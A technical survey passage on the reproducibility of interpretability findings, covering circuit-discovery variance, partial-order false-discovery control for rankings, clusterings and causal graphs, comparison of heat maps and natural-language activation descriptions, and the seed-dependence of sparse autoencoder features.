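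Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and asked how much it would change with another sample. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions, on three tasks: subject-verb agreement, indirect object identification (working out who receives something in a short story) and Greater-Than (completing a date range with a later year). They drew 100 bootstrap data sets and repeated the whole EAP-IG search on each one. They kept the models fixed, so the results concern what the search finds in a given model, not whether a retrained model would contain the same circuit.

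The instability begins with the edge scores. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was about half its mean. With the fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Under bootstrap resampling, pairs of circuits for the same model and task had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. The average was 0.790 when the researchers generated fresh data sets and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. For two circuits with 20 edges each, an index of 0.56 means they share about 14 edges, and 0.8 means about 18.

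Fresh data gave more stable circuits, which is surprising because a bootstrap sample is supposed to imitate a fresh sample of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable under changes in the prompts than individual edges are under sampling noise. But the data sets may have differed in other ways. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs under bootstrap resampling and on only 15% with fresh data sets. The paraphrase average also leaves out subject-verb agreement, where the prompts were too simple to reword. The gap between 0.561 and 0.790 is therefore weak evidence about which kind of change matters more.

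The bootstrap results also vary a lot between models and tasks. The error in this table is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

| Task | Model | Average error | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.39 |
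| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that a circuit should have an average index above 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap samples, to be called stable. Only GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-verb agreement meets this threshold. That circuit has just one edge under almost every setting they tried, so perfect agreement between reruns is not very impressive. Without that case, the average index falls from about 0.56 to 0.50.

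Yu and Kumbier's screening step would have removed half of these cases before any test of stability. The Llama circuits for indirect objects and subject-verb agreement disagree with the full model on at least two thirds of inputs, so they describe it poorly whether or not they are stable. But poor fit can't explain all of the instability, because the Greater-Than circuits match the model on 79% of inputs and their average index is still only 0.33 or 0.42. Méloux and colleagues also conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models, but two model sizes are weak evidence for that, and the Llama circuits fit worse on both tasks where the table allows a comparison.

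Changing the search settings could alter the circuit even more. The researchers tried seven combinations of settings on the instruction-following Llama model and compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. On indirect objects, the lowest index was 0.071, for circuits of nine and six edges that shared only one. On Greater-Than, the lowest was 0.086, for circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three.

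A low index doesn't always mean that two circuits conflict. The study's appendix reports an index of 0.016 for the original Llama model on indirect objects, but one setting produced a circuit with 448 edges and the other produced one with seven. The highest possible index for sets of these sizes is 7/448, or 0.016, so the large circuit must contain all of the small one.

Counting individual edges is more informative. Méloux and colleagues varied many settings together on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, which produced 330 circuits. Of the 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared at least once, 94 in at least 30% of the circuits, and only seven in more than 70%. *CIRCUS* (2026) makes this kind of count into a method by running the search under a family of settings, calculating how often each edge appears, and sorting the edges into core, contingent and noise. The frequencies depend on which settings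 the analyst includes, as the paper acknowledges. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's limit on false discoveries also isn't guaranteed to hold for them, because its proof needs two independent halves of the data, and two searches of the same prompts under different settings aren't independent.

The circuit found also depends on how the prompts are corrupted. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the numbers that represent each word, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and their overlap varied most at around 0.2. Changing the amplitude changes what the experiment tests, because the edges that respond to a slight disturbance may not be the ones that respond to a large one. They therefore recommend testing a range of amplitudes and reporting how the circuit changes.

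### Sampling noise or several good circuits

Circuits could be unstable for two reasons. One is sampling variance. A finite set of prompts gives noisy scores, so edges near the cut-off move in and out of the circuit. More prompts or better estimates would reduce this. The other is non-identifiability, where several circuits satisfy the criteria equally well, so even unlimited data couldn't single one out. Méloux and colleagues say their results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, because some of the variation could come from limited data or approximation error.

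A stable result is also not necessarily a better explanation than the alternatives. If two circuits explain a behaviour equally well and the search always breaks ties in favour of the earlier layers, every rerun will return the same circuit.

The study has other limits. It tested only edge attribution patching and its variants, though Méloux and colleagues argue that any method that averages noisy scores and then applies a cut-off will face similar problems. Exact scores took too much compute to calculate for anything but GPT-2 small on two tasks. All three tasks follow simple rules. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, so it could miss a stable core of important edges if the unimportant edges around it change between reruns.

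A follow-up, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), found that better estimates do help. EAP-IG scores an edge by multiplying the total change in its value by the average gradient. The paper's method, CEAP, multiplies the change at each step by the gradient at that step and adds the results. Suppose a value rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in the second, where it is 3. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 × 2 = 2, although most of the change happened where the output responded weakly. CEAP gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, so at least some of the instability under resampling was noise from the scoring method.

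Rewording the prompts changed the circuits, and better scoring didn't solve this. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts, which were written in several templates (fixed sentence patterns). The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. If the model processes the two groups differently, adding more prompts can't remove this difference.

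This seems to conflict with the index of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts. The difference may arise because their circuits average over a whole data set. If each paraphrased data set contains a similar mix of sentence patterns, the averages can agree even though no single circuit handles all the patterns.

Wu and colleagues also tested models trained to use few connections, which they hoped would need only one circuit per task. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but circuits for different tasks did too, so the increase may only mean that the same components were used for several tasks. Since people can phrase a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it. Their template experiments used small models and simple tasks, so larger models might behave differently. Still, a researcher who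 resamples prompts from one template can support only a claim about that template. To claim that a circuit handles subject-verb agreement in general, they would also have to vary the sentence pattern.

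## Comparing results that are not simple lists

In stability analysis, the analyst can count a finding only if they recognise it when it recurs. This is easy for named features and manageable for clusters, but other results are harder to compare. Two rankings can contain the same features in a different order, two causal graphs can look different but have the same implications for the data, and two paragraphs of text can share a theme but no details.

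### Two measures can disagree about the same rankings

Suppose an analyst runs two procedures, X and Y, twice each and compares the three features they rank highest.

| Procedure | First run | Second run | Jaccard index | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A, B, C | C, B, A | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Y | A, B, C | A, B, D | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Gan and colleagues used average overlap, among other measures, in their study of benchmark data sets. It averages the share of features that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two and so on. These shares are 0, 1/2 and 1 for X, and 1, 1 and 2/3 for Y.

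X is more stable by the Jaccard index, and Y is more stable by average overlap. Kendall's τ gives X an even lower score of −1, which indicates a complete reversal. The right measure depends on the claim. If the analyst wants to report that A, B and C matter, their order is irrelevant and X is the more stable of the two. If the claim is that A matters most, X fails because the reversal changes which of the three ranks first.

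Gan and colleagues found a similar conflict on real data when they studied dimension reduction, which compresses many features into a few, often so that an analyst can plot the records as a map. One of their measures checks whether clusters of points on the map recur, and another checks whether each record keeps the same nearest neighbours. A deep autoencoder, a neural network that compresses records and then rebuilds them, had the most stable neighbours of all the methods but the least stable clusters. An analyst who chose the measure after seeing the results could have presented the autoencoder as either the most or the least stable method.

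### Ordering results from "no discoveries" upwards

What counts as a false discovery is clear in a list of features but less clear in a clustering. *Model Selection over Partially Ordered Sets* (Taeb, Bühlmann and Chandrasekaran, 2023) gives the most general definition so far. It starts with an example of three items whose true clusters are {a, b} and {c}, and a procedure that puts all three in one cluster.

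Counting pairs gives two false discoveries, because the procedure wrongly puts c with a and c with b. But a and b belong together, so putting c with one also puts it with the other. Pair counting therefore counts one mistake twice. The overcounting grows with the size of the clusters. Merging two true clusters of ten items each produces 100 false pairs.

Taeb and colleagues instead arrange all possible results in a partial order. This is a relation, written x ⪯ y and read here as "x fits inside y", with three properties:

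- Every result fits inside itself.
- If x fits inside y and y fits inside z, then x fits inside z.
- Two different results can't each fit inside the other.

The order is partial because sometimes neither of two results fits inside the other. One clustering fits inside another if each of its clusters lies within a cluster of the other. For example, {{a, b}, {c}} fits inside {{a, b, c}}, but {{a, b}, {c}} and {{a}, {b, c}} aren't comparable.

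The least element is the result that contains no discoveries and fits inside every other result. In clustering, it puts each item in its own cluster. A result's rank measures its complexity as the number of smallest possible steps needed to reach it from the least element. In clustering, each step merges two clusters, so the rank is the number of items minus the number of clusters.

The last ingredient is a similarity function ρ(x, y), which measures how much two results have in common. It must satisfy three conditions. It lies between 0 and the smaller of the two ranks, it never falls when one of the results grows, and it equals the rank of x exactly when x fits inside y. The number of false discoveries in an estimate x̂, when the truth is x*, is then

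FD = rank(x̂) − ρ(x̂, x*)

For clustering, ρ is the rank of the largest clustering that fits inside both the estimate and the truth. In the example, the estimate {a, b, c} has rank 3 − 1 = 2. The largest clustering that fits inside both is {a, b}, {c}, which has rank 3 − 2 = 1. The estimate therefore contains 2 − 1 = 1 false discovery. Merging the two clusters of ten also counts as one false discovery, the same as adding a single stray item to a cluster, which may seem too lenient.

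The same definitions cover other kinds of result.

| Result | No discoveries | Rank | Similarity of two results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature list | Empty list | Number of features | Features in both |
| Clustering | Every item alone | Items minus clusters | Rank of the largest clustering inside both |
| Partial ranking | No comparisons | Number of comparisons | Comparisons in both |
| Full ranking | A base ranking, such as last year's | Pairs in the opposite order to the base | Reversed pairs in both |
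| Causal graph | No connections | Number of connections | Connections in the densest graph inside both |

The analyst has to decide what "no discoveries" means, and this choice can completely change the number of false discoveries. Suppose k-means splits a structureless cloud of points, which is really a single group, into four clusters. If a discovery means that points belong together, the result contains no false discoveries, because all the points do belong together. Taeb and colleagues also describe the reverse order, in which "no discoveries" means that everything is in one group, and a discovery means that groups differ. The same result then contains three false discoveries. The reverse order is better suited to a researcher who reports new tumour subtypes, because that researcher is claiming that patients differ.

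### Causal graphs and directions in space

A causal graph draws an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. With only two variables, X → Y and Y → X both imply that X and Y are statistically dependent, and observations alone generally can't distinguish them. If two reruns return different graphs, comparing them arrow by arrow would count this as a disagreement, even though the data didn't determine the direction. Taeb and colleagues therefore treat all graphs that imply the same conditional independencies (which variables become unrelated once others are known) as a single result. They draw an arrow where its direction is the same in all of those graphs, and a plain line where the direction varies.

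Some results vary smoothly, such as the directions of greatest variation that principal component analysis finds in data. If two reruns find lines 10 degrees apart, the lines share only a point, so a measure of exact overlap would be zero. Taeb and colleagues instead use the squared cosine of the angle, which here is 0.97. For planes and larger subspaces, they add up the squared cosines of the angles between them. To compare two sets of separate source signals, they find the best pairing between the sets and add up the squared cosines. Researchers use a similar method to match the features learned by sparse autoencoders.

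The framework still requires choosing a similarity function. Taeb and colleagues compare choosing a good one to choosing a loss function for an estimate. A function based on the largest result that fits inside both results being compared is always valid, but it would score the two lines at zero.

### Building a stable result one step at a time

The subsampling algorithm generalises stability selection:

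1. Split the data into random halves 50 times, which gives 100 half-samples.
2. Run the procedure on every half-sample.
3. Start from the least element.
4. List the results that are one step up, and calculate how strongly the 100 runs support each step.
5. Take the step with the most support if it reaches 1 − α, where α is a tolerance the analyst sets below one half. Then repeat from step 4.
6. Stop when no step has enough support, and report the current result.

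The support for a step from u to v is the average of ρ(v, x) − ρ(u, x) over the runs, divided by the largest possible gain from that step. Here x is the result of a run.

Suppose there are ten runs. Six return {a, b}, {c}, two return {a, b, c} and two return {a}, {b, c}. With α = 0.3, a step needs support of at least 0.7. Joining a and b has support 0.8, because eight runs put them together, so the algorithm takes that step. Adding c to the pair has support 0.4, because only four runs put c with a or b, so the algorithm stops and reports {a, b}, {c}.

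The guarantee limits the average number of false discoveries:

E(FD) ≤ Σₖ qₖ² / ((1 − 2α)sₖ)

Here k runs over the ranks, sₖ is the number of distinct steps that lead to rank k, and qₖ is the total support for those steps from an average half-sample. Steps that always add the same amount of truth count as one. For a feature list, adding feature A is the same step whatever is already on the list, so there is only one term, with s₁ = p and q₁ = q. Writing π for 1 − α then gives Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound, q² / ((2π − 1)p).

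For a full ranking of 30 items, s₁ is 29, the number of neighbouring pairs in the base ranking. If the half-samples reverse three of these pairs on average, the neighbouring pairs contribute 3² / (0.4 × 29) = 0.78 to the bound at α = 0.3. Pairs further apart add their own terms. Clustering 20 items involves over a billion distinct steps, compared with 190 for a full ranking of 20. Taeb and colleagues warn that computation and several of their bounds depend on the number of distinct steps.

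The bound requires independent records from one source, a discrete collection of results with a least element and a rank, and a similarity function with whole-number values. It also needs versions of the two assumptions behind the original theorem. At each rank, the procedure must give true steps at least as much support on average as false ones, and all false steps must have the same average support. The second assumption is milder than exchangeability but still demanding. For rankings, it means that all pairs that are equally far apart in the base ranking, and whose true order hasn't changed, must have the same chance of appearing reversed. But pairs with nearly equal scores will usually swap more often than the others.

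### What the experiments found

Taeb and colleagues compared the algorithm with a single run on the full data, using simulated rankings of 30 items, clusterings of 20 items and causal graphs of ten variables. They tuned it to allow an average of at most three false discoveries for rankings and clusterings, and two for causal graphs. Over 50 trials per setting, it met the target in every setting. It made fewer false discoveries than the single run, but also fewer true ones, especially in the harder settings. The ranking simulation favoured the algorithm in one respect, because it spaced the items' strengths evenly apart from a few swapped pairs, which roughly satisfies the assumption about equal chances.

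On real data, they ranked six tennis players from their matches up to the end of 2022. The resulting partial ranking placed Djokovic and Nadal above Berdych, Murray and Wawrinka, and Federer above Berdych and Wawrinka. It didn't order Djokovic, Nadal and Federer among themselves, or Federer relative to Murray. A full ranking would have had to order all of these pairs.

The algorithm also searched for causal links among 11 signalling molecules, using 854 measurements. It found six connections, fewer than earlier analyses that had no explicit error control. It gave a direction for only two, and both are reversed in the consensus network that Taeb and colleagues use for comparison. This is consistent with the theorem, since the target allowed two false discoveries on average, but it shows why an analyst should still check a stable graph against other evidence.

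Continuous results get a much weaker guarantee. For subspaces and source signals, part of the bound is

(2α + 2√α) / (1 − α) × (average number of discoveries in one half-sample run)

At α = 0.3 the multiplier is 2.4, so the limit on false discoveries is useless because it is more than twice the total number of discoveries in a run. Even at α = 0.01, where a step needs 99% support, this part of the limit alone allows false discoveries equal to 22% of that total. A second part depends on how many false discoveries a single half-sample run makes, which the analyst usually doesn't know. Taeb and colleagues leave a general theory for continuous results to future work.

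### Stable pieces may not fit together

Counting findings one at a time has another weakness. Each of them may be stable although they can't all belong to one interpretation. Suppose three reruns rank three features as follows:

| Rerun | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Suppose three reruns rank features A, B and C, with A above B in two reruns, B above C in two, and C above A in two. If we keep comparisons that hold in at least 0.6 of the reruns, we keep all three, but no ranking can satisfy them all. A stricter threshold makes such loops rarer. Every ranking breaks at least one comparison in a loop, so the comparisons in a loop of m features can't all have a frequency above 1 − 1/m. With a threshold of 0.9, a contradictory loop must contain at least ten features.

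Clusterings have the same problem. Suppose 40% of reruns return {a, b, c}, 30% return {a, b} and {c}, and 30% return {a} and {b, c}. Then a and b are together in 70% of reruns, and so are b and c, but a and c are together in only 40%. With a threshold of 0.7, an analyst would keep the first two pairs and reject the third, but any clustering that puts a with b and b with c must also put a with c.

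The step-by-step algorithm avoids contradictions because every step leads to a valid result. In this example, it joins a and b with support 0.7, adds c with support 0.7, and reports {a, b, c}. That clustering is coherent, but 60% of the reruns returned a different one, so an analyst who reports it should also say how often the complete clustering appeared.

Any set of features is a valid list, but the edges of a circuit have to work together. The seven edges that recurred most often in Méloux and colleagues' Greater-Than circuits, for example, may not be able to do the task on their own. To find out, a researcher would have to run the model with only those edges active. If a model has two alternative routes and the search finds each of them half the time, a high threshold for recurrence could remove both and leave a fragment that does nothing.

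### Heat maps

A heat map colours each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to a model's output. Gan and colleagues limited their study to tables of data and left out visual interpretations, so their results are of little help in deciding how to compare two heat maps.

The simplest way to compare two saliency maps is to keep the brightest pixels in each and calculate a Jaccard index, but this index is sensitive to small shifts. If one rerun highlights a square of 10 by 10 pixels and the next highlights the same square moved five pixels to the right, the squares share 50 of 150 pixels, an index of 0.33. If the square moves ten pixels, the index is zero, although a viewer might reasonably say that both maps highlight the same part of the image, such as a dog's ear.

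Heat maps can be put in a partial order. *Model Selection over Partially Ordered Sets* does not include them among its nine examples, but its treatment of changepoints (the moments when signals change) has the same structure. The analyst first rounds each pixel's brightness to a whole number, for example from 0 to 10. One map fits inside another if none of its pixels is brighter than the same pixel in the other. The least element is a blank map, the rank is the total brightness, and the number of false discoveries is the brightness in excess of the true map, summed over all pixels. Rounding makes the collection of maps discrete, but the order still compares each pixel only with the same pixel in the other map, so a patch that moves by its own width counts as entirely false.

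A more practical option is to divide the image into regions before the first rerun, such as the ear, the nose and the background, and to record which regions each map highlights. This turns the heat map into a list of named items. If every rerun trains the model on a random half of the data and then explains the same image, the analysis can use Shah and Samworth's complementary pairs. With 50 regions, five highlighted per run and a threshold of 0.9, at most about 0.6 regions with a low chance of selection would pass on average. The finding is coarser and depends on how the regions were drawn.

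### Text descriptions of a model's activity

Free text is the hardest kind of result to compare, and it is becoming more important. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain a network completely through its components. The team now favours work that could help AI safety within about 18 months, and it considers translating a model's internal activity into text tractable.

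*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two language models. The first describes an activation in words. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one point in a text. The second tries to rebuild those numbers from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Because the first model picks its words partly at random, an analyst who reruns it on the same activation, with nothing else changed, may get a different description.

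To compare descriptions, an analyst must decide when two of them match. Requiring identical wording is too strict, but the analyst could split each description into separate claims, ask a person or a language model which claims mean the same thing, and calculate how often each one recurs. These frequencies depend on how specific the claims are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that when a text refers to a historical dynasty, a description may wrongly say that the text mentions a particular king. If ten descriptions name ten different kings, each name has a frequency of 0.1, but the claim that the text concerns this dynasty has a frequency of 1.

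Claims like these have a natural partial order, because a claim about a particular king implies one about his dynasty. The least element would be an empty description. But the claims have no obvious rank, since there is no clear number of equal steps between "Korean history" and the name of a king. Without a rank, the formula for false discoveries can't be used. Vague claims also recur too easily. For example, "The text is in English" would be perfectly stable for most English texts. A useful baseline would be how often descriptions of unrelated activations match under the same rule.

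No one seems to have directly measured how well repeated descriptions of one activation agree. The nearest evidence compares descriptions at neighbouring tokens in the same text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recur across adjacent tokens are more likely to be true. This is encouraging for stability analysis because it suggests that counting how often a claim recurs can help separate true claims from invented ones. But neighbouring activations come from the same passage, so they aren't independent reruns, and the researchers could check only claims about the text. Claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to verify. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming findings with other methods.

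Two descriptions may differ in meaning even if the second model reconstructs nearly the same activation from both, so similar reconstructions may not be a reliable sign that descriptions match. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which two autoencoders were trained on the same small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from sensible example descriptions and the other from deliberately false ones. After training, they explained almost the same share of the variation in the activations (70% and 68%), but another language model judged 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims to be plausible and only 0.7% of the second's.

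Both autoencoders described the same passage about exercise equipment, which broke off at the letters "exer". The first called it marketing for exercise rehabilitation, and the second called it a book. Both correctly reported the final letters, and the experiment's authors suggest that a few such details may be enough for a good reconstruction. Ordinary reruns may agree better, because the model was small and false starting descriptions are a much larger change than a new random seed. But a matching rule based on reconstruction could treat two descriptions as the same finding even when a reader would understand them differently.

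## Features learned by sparse autoencoders

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to break a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. Each training run produces its own list of parts, which have no names that carry over to the next run, and nobody knows in advance how many parts a complete list would contain. Sparse autoencoders are therefore a hard test of whether stability analysis can work for any interpretation method. There is plenty of data for this test, since one group trained 96 of them on the same model.

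In this literature, a feature is a pattern that the autoencoder has learned to detect, not a measured variable such as age.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

GPT-2 small represents each token of a text as an activation of 768 numbers. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because one number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation as a sum of a few items from a much larger collection:

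z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the activation and ĥ is its reconstruction. The list z has one value per feature, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature, which the feature adds to the reconstruction, scaled by the feature's value. If feature 12 has the value 3, feature 905 has the value 0.5 and the rest are zero, the reconstruction is three times direction 12 plus half of direction 905, plus the constant b_dec. The set of directions is called the dictionary. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which might all contain adverbs such as "often".

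Autoencoders differ in how they keep z sparse. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. An older type sets negative values to zero and adds an L1 penalty on the total size of z, much as the Lasso penalizes large weights. With either type, training can produce many different solutions, depending on the random starting weights.

### Matching features from two runs

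Most studies compare decoder directions by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Under a common rule, two directions match if their cosine is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Chance matches fall well below this threshold because unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. For a random direction, the best match among 16,384 other random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15.

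The analyst also has to decide whether two features may share a partner. Suppose one run learns features A and B, and another learns X and Y, with these cosines:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour pairs both A and B with X. One-to-one assignment instead uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total cosine. It pairs A with X and B with Y, for a total of 1.1, which leaves B without a real match because its cosine with Y is only 0.2. In practice, the choice rarely matters. When Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues applied both rules to the same autoencoders, the sets of matched features had a Jaccard index of 0.978.

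### How much the seed changes

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on the same layer of the language model Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the starting weights differed. They then matched the two sets of features one to one, once by decoder directions and once by encoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30%.

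Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one run. With nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of a typical run's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Runs overlapped more when dictionaries were smaller, fewer features were active, or training was longer.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and another language model, given that description, could predict fairly accurately where the feature would be active. The feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it and responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

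### How often each feature comes back

Two runs can show that a feature failed to recur once, but not how often it would recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. They took one run as the anchor and calculated a reappearance probability for each of its features:

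p̂ᵢ = (other runs with a feature whose cosine with feature i is at least 0.7) / 95

This is a selection frequency, the same quantity that stability selection calculates for named features. Here, though, the candidates are only the features found in the anchor run, so a feature missed in that run has no frequency. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the calculation with five different anchors.

The mean was about 0.75. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The other 38% were spread between those two levels. When autoencoders were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights as a negative control, the stable share collapsed, but automatic descriptions of those features could still look plausible.

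The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 5% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 12% | 50% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 58 | 88% | 3% | 62% |

The L1 autoencoder had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Among the TopK autoencoders, allowing more active features improved the reconstruction but reduced stability.

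Longer training doesn't remove the problem. The share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, even with ten billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion rose from 2% with five million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the large run, so an autoencoder can work well long before its features become stable. The 29% figure may be too high, because the runs probably shared their starting weights. Two of the paper's three example pairs of matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely with independent random starts.

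### Whether the unstable features matter

The unstable features in GPT-2 were mostly about spelling. A typical unstable feature was described as "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words", and a typical stable one as the phrase "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions.

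Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much each group contributes. They set N randomly chosen stable features to zero and, separately, 4N unstable ones, using more because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%) and more weakly. They measured how much worse the reconstruction became, then put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Removing the unstable features had little effect on either measure, while removing the stable ones did much more harm.

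This is good evidence that unstable features matter little on average, but weak evidence about any particular feature, because one that is important in very few texts would hardly change an average over all tokens.

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) examined 141 rarely active features from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. They measured a feature's stability as its average cosine similarity with its matched features in two other runs. They then gave a language model several examples that activated the feature and one that didn't, and asked it to identify the one that didn't. It succeeded reliably for nine of the 17 features with a stability of at least 0.5 (53%), but for only 12% of all 141. Checking only the stable features therefore reduced the number of checks per success by a factor of 4.4.

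But the stability filter also discarded four of the five features linked to working parts of proteins, such as the places where they bind zinc. These are the kind of findings a biologist would want. One of the four was active on a histidine (one of the 20 standard amino acids) in a short sequence found in many enzymes. Among all histidines, the feature was 114 times as concentrated on that sequence as chance would predict.

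A simpler filter, which kept features active mainly on a single amino acid, did better. It retained four of the five and requires only one autoencoder. However, Jedryszek and Crook devised it after looking at the same 141 features, and the language model's judgements relied heavily on amino-acid identity, so the comparison needs repeating on new data.

### Different directions in the same subspace

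A feature can fail to recur even though the next run has learned the same thing in another form. Suppose one run learns three features that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1)

Another run learns these three:

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

The highest cosine between any feature in one set and any feature in the other is 0.67, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same subspace, so the runs agree perfectly if we compare subspaces instead of features.

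Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of a run occupied about 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The main dimensions that unstable features occupied in one run also described the unstable features of other runs well. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture 60% of any direction's squared length on average, so some of this agreement is expected by chance. But when the researchers used fewer dimensions, the fit across runs was also close to the fit within a run.

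They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true features pointed in unrelated directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding many features into a small subspace is therefore enough to cause instability, but it may not cause all the instability in real models. Jedryszek and Crook looked for a subspace shared by the zinc-binding and enzyme features in Boltz-1 and found none, though they could test only five features.

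The unit of comparison also matters in networks that solve equations from physics. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports that matched features from different autoencoder seeds had an average cosine of only about 0.35, but that its measure of how localised the causal effects are was stable when the physics network itself was retrained. A researcher could therefore defend a claim about localisation but not one about a particular feature.

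### Predicting stability from a single run

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single run which features would recur in other runs, because training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute. They trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 features on Pythia-70m, using three seeds for each value of k. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other runs.

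| k | Features ever active enough to assess | Stable, as a share of all features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97% | 64% |
| 128 | 89% | 56% |
| 256 | 21% | 3% |

Most of the features at k = 256 were almost never active, but inactivity doesn't fully explain the collapse, because only about 16% of the active features were stable. A likely reason is that each activation in this model has only 512 numbers, so there are many ways to build the same activation with 256 features per token.

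To predict which features were stable, Lim and colleagues gave a simple classifier six statistics about each feature, including how often and how strongly it was active. At k = 64, the classifier reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for frequency of activation alone. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

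Neighbour crowding, a feature's average cosine with the ten nearest features in its own dictionary, was the best single predictor, at 0.816. Features in crowded regions were more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they reasoned that every run would have to learn an isolated direction, while different runs could learn different directions in a crowded region.

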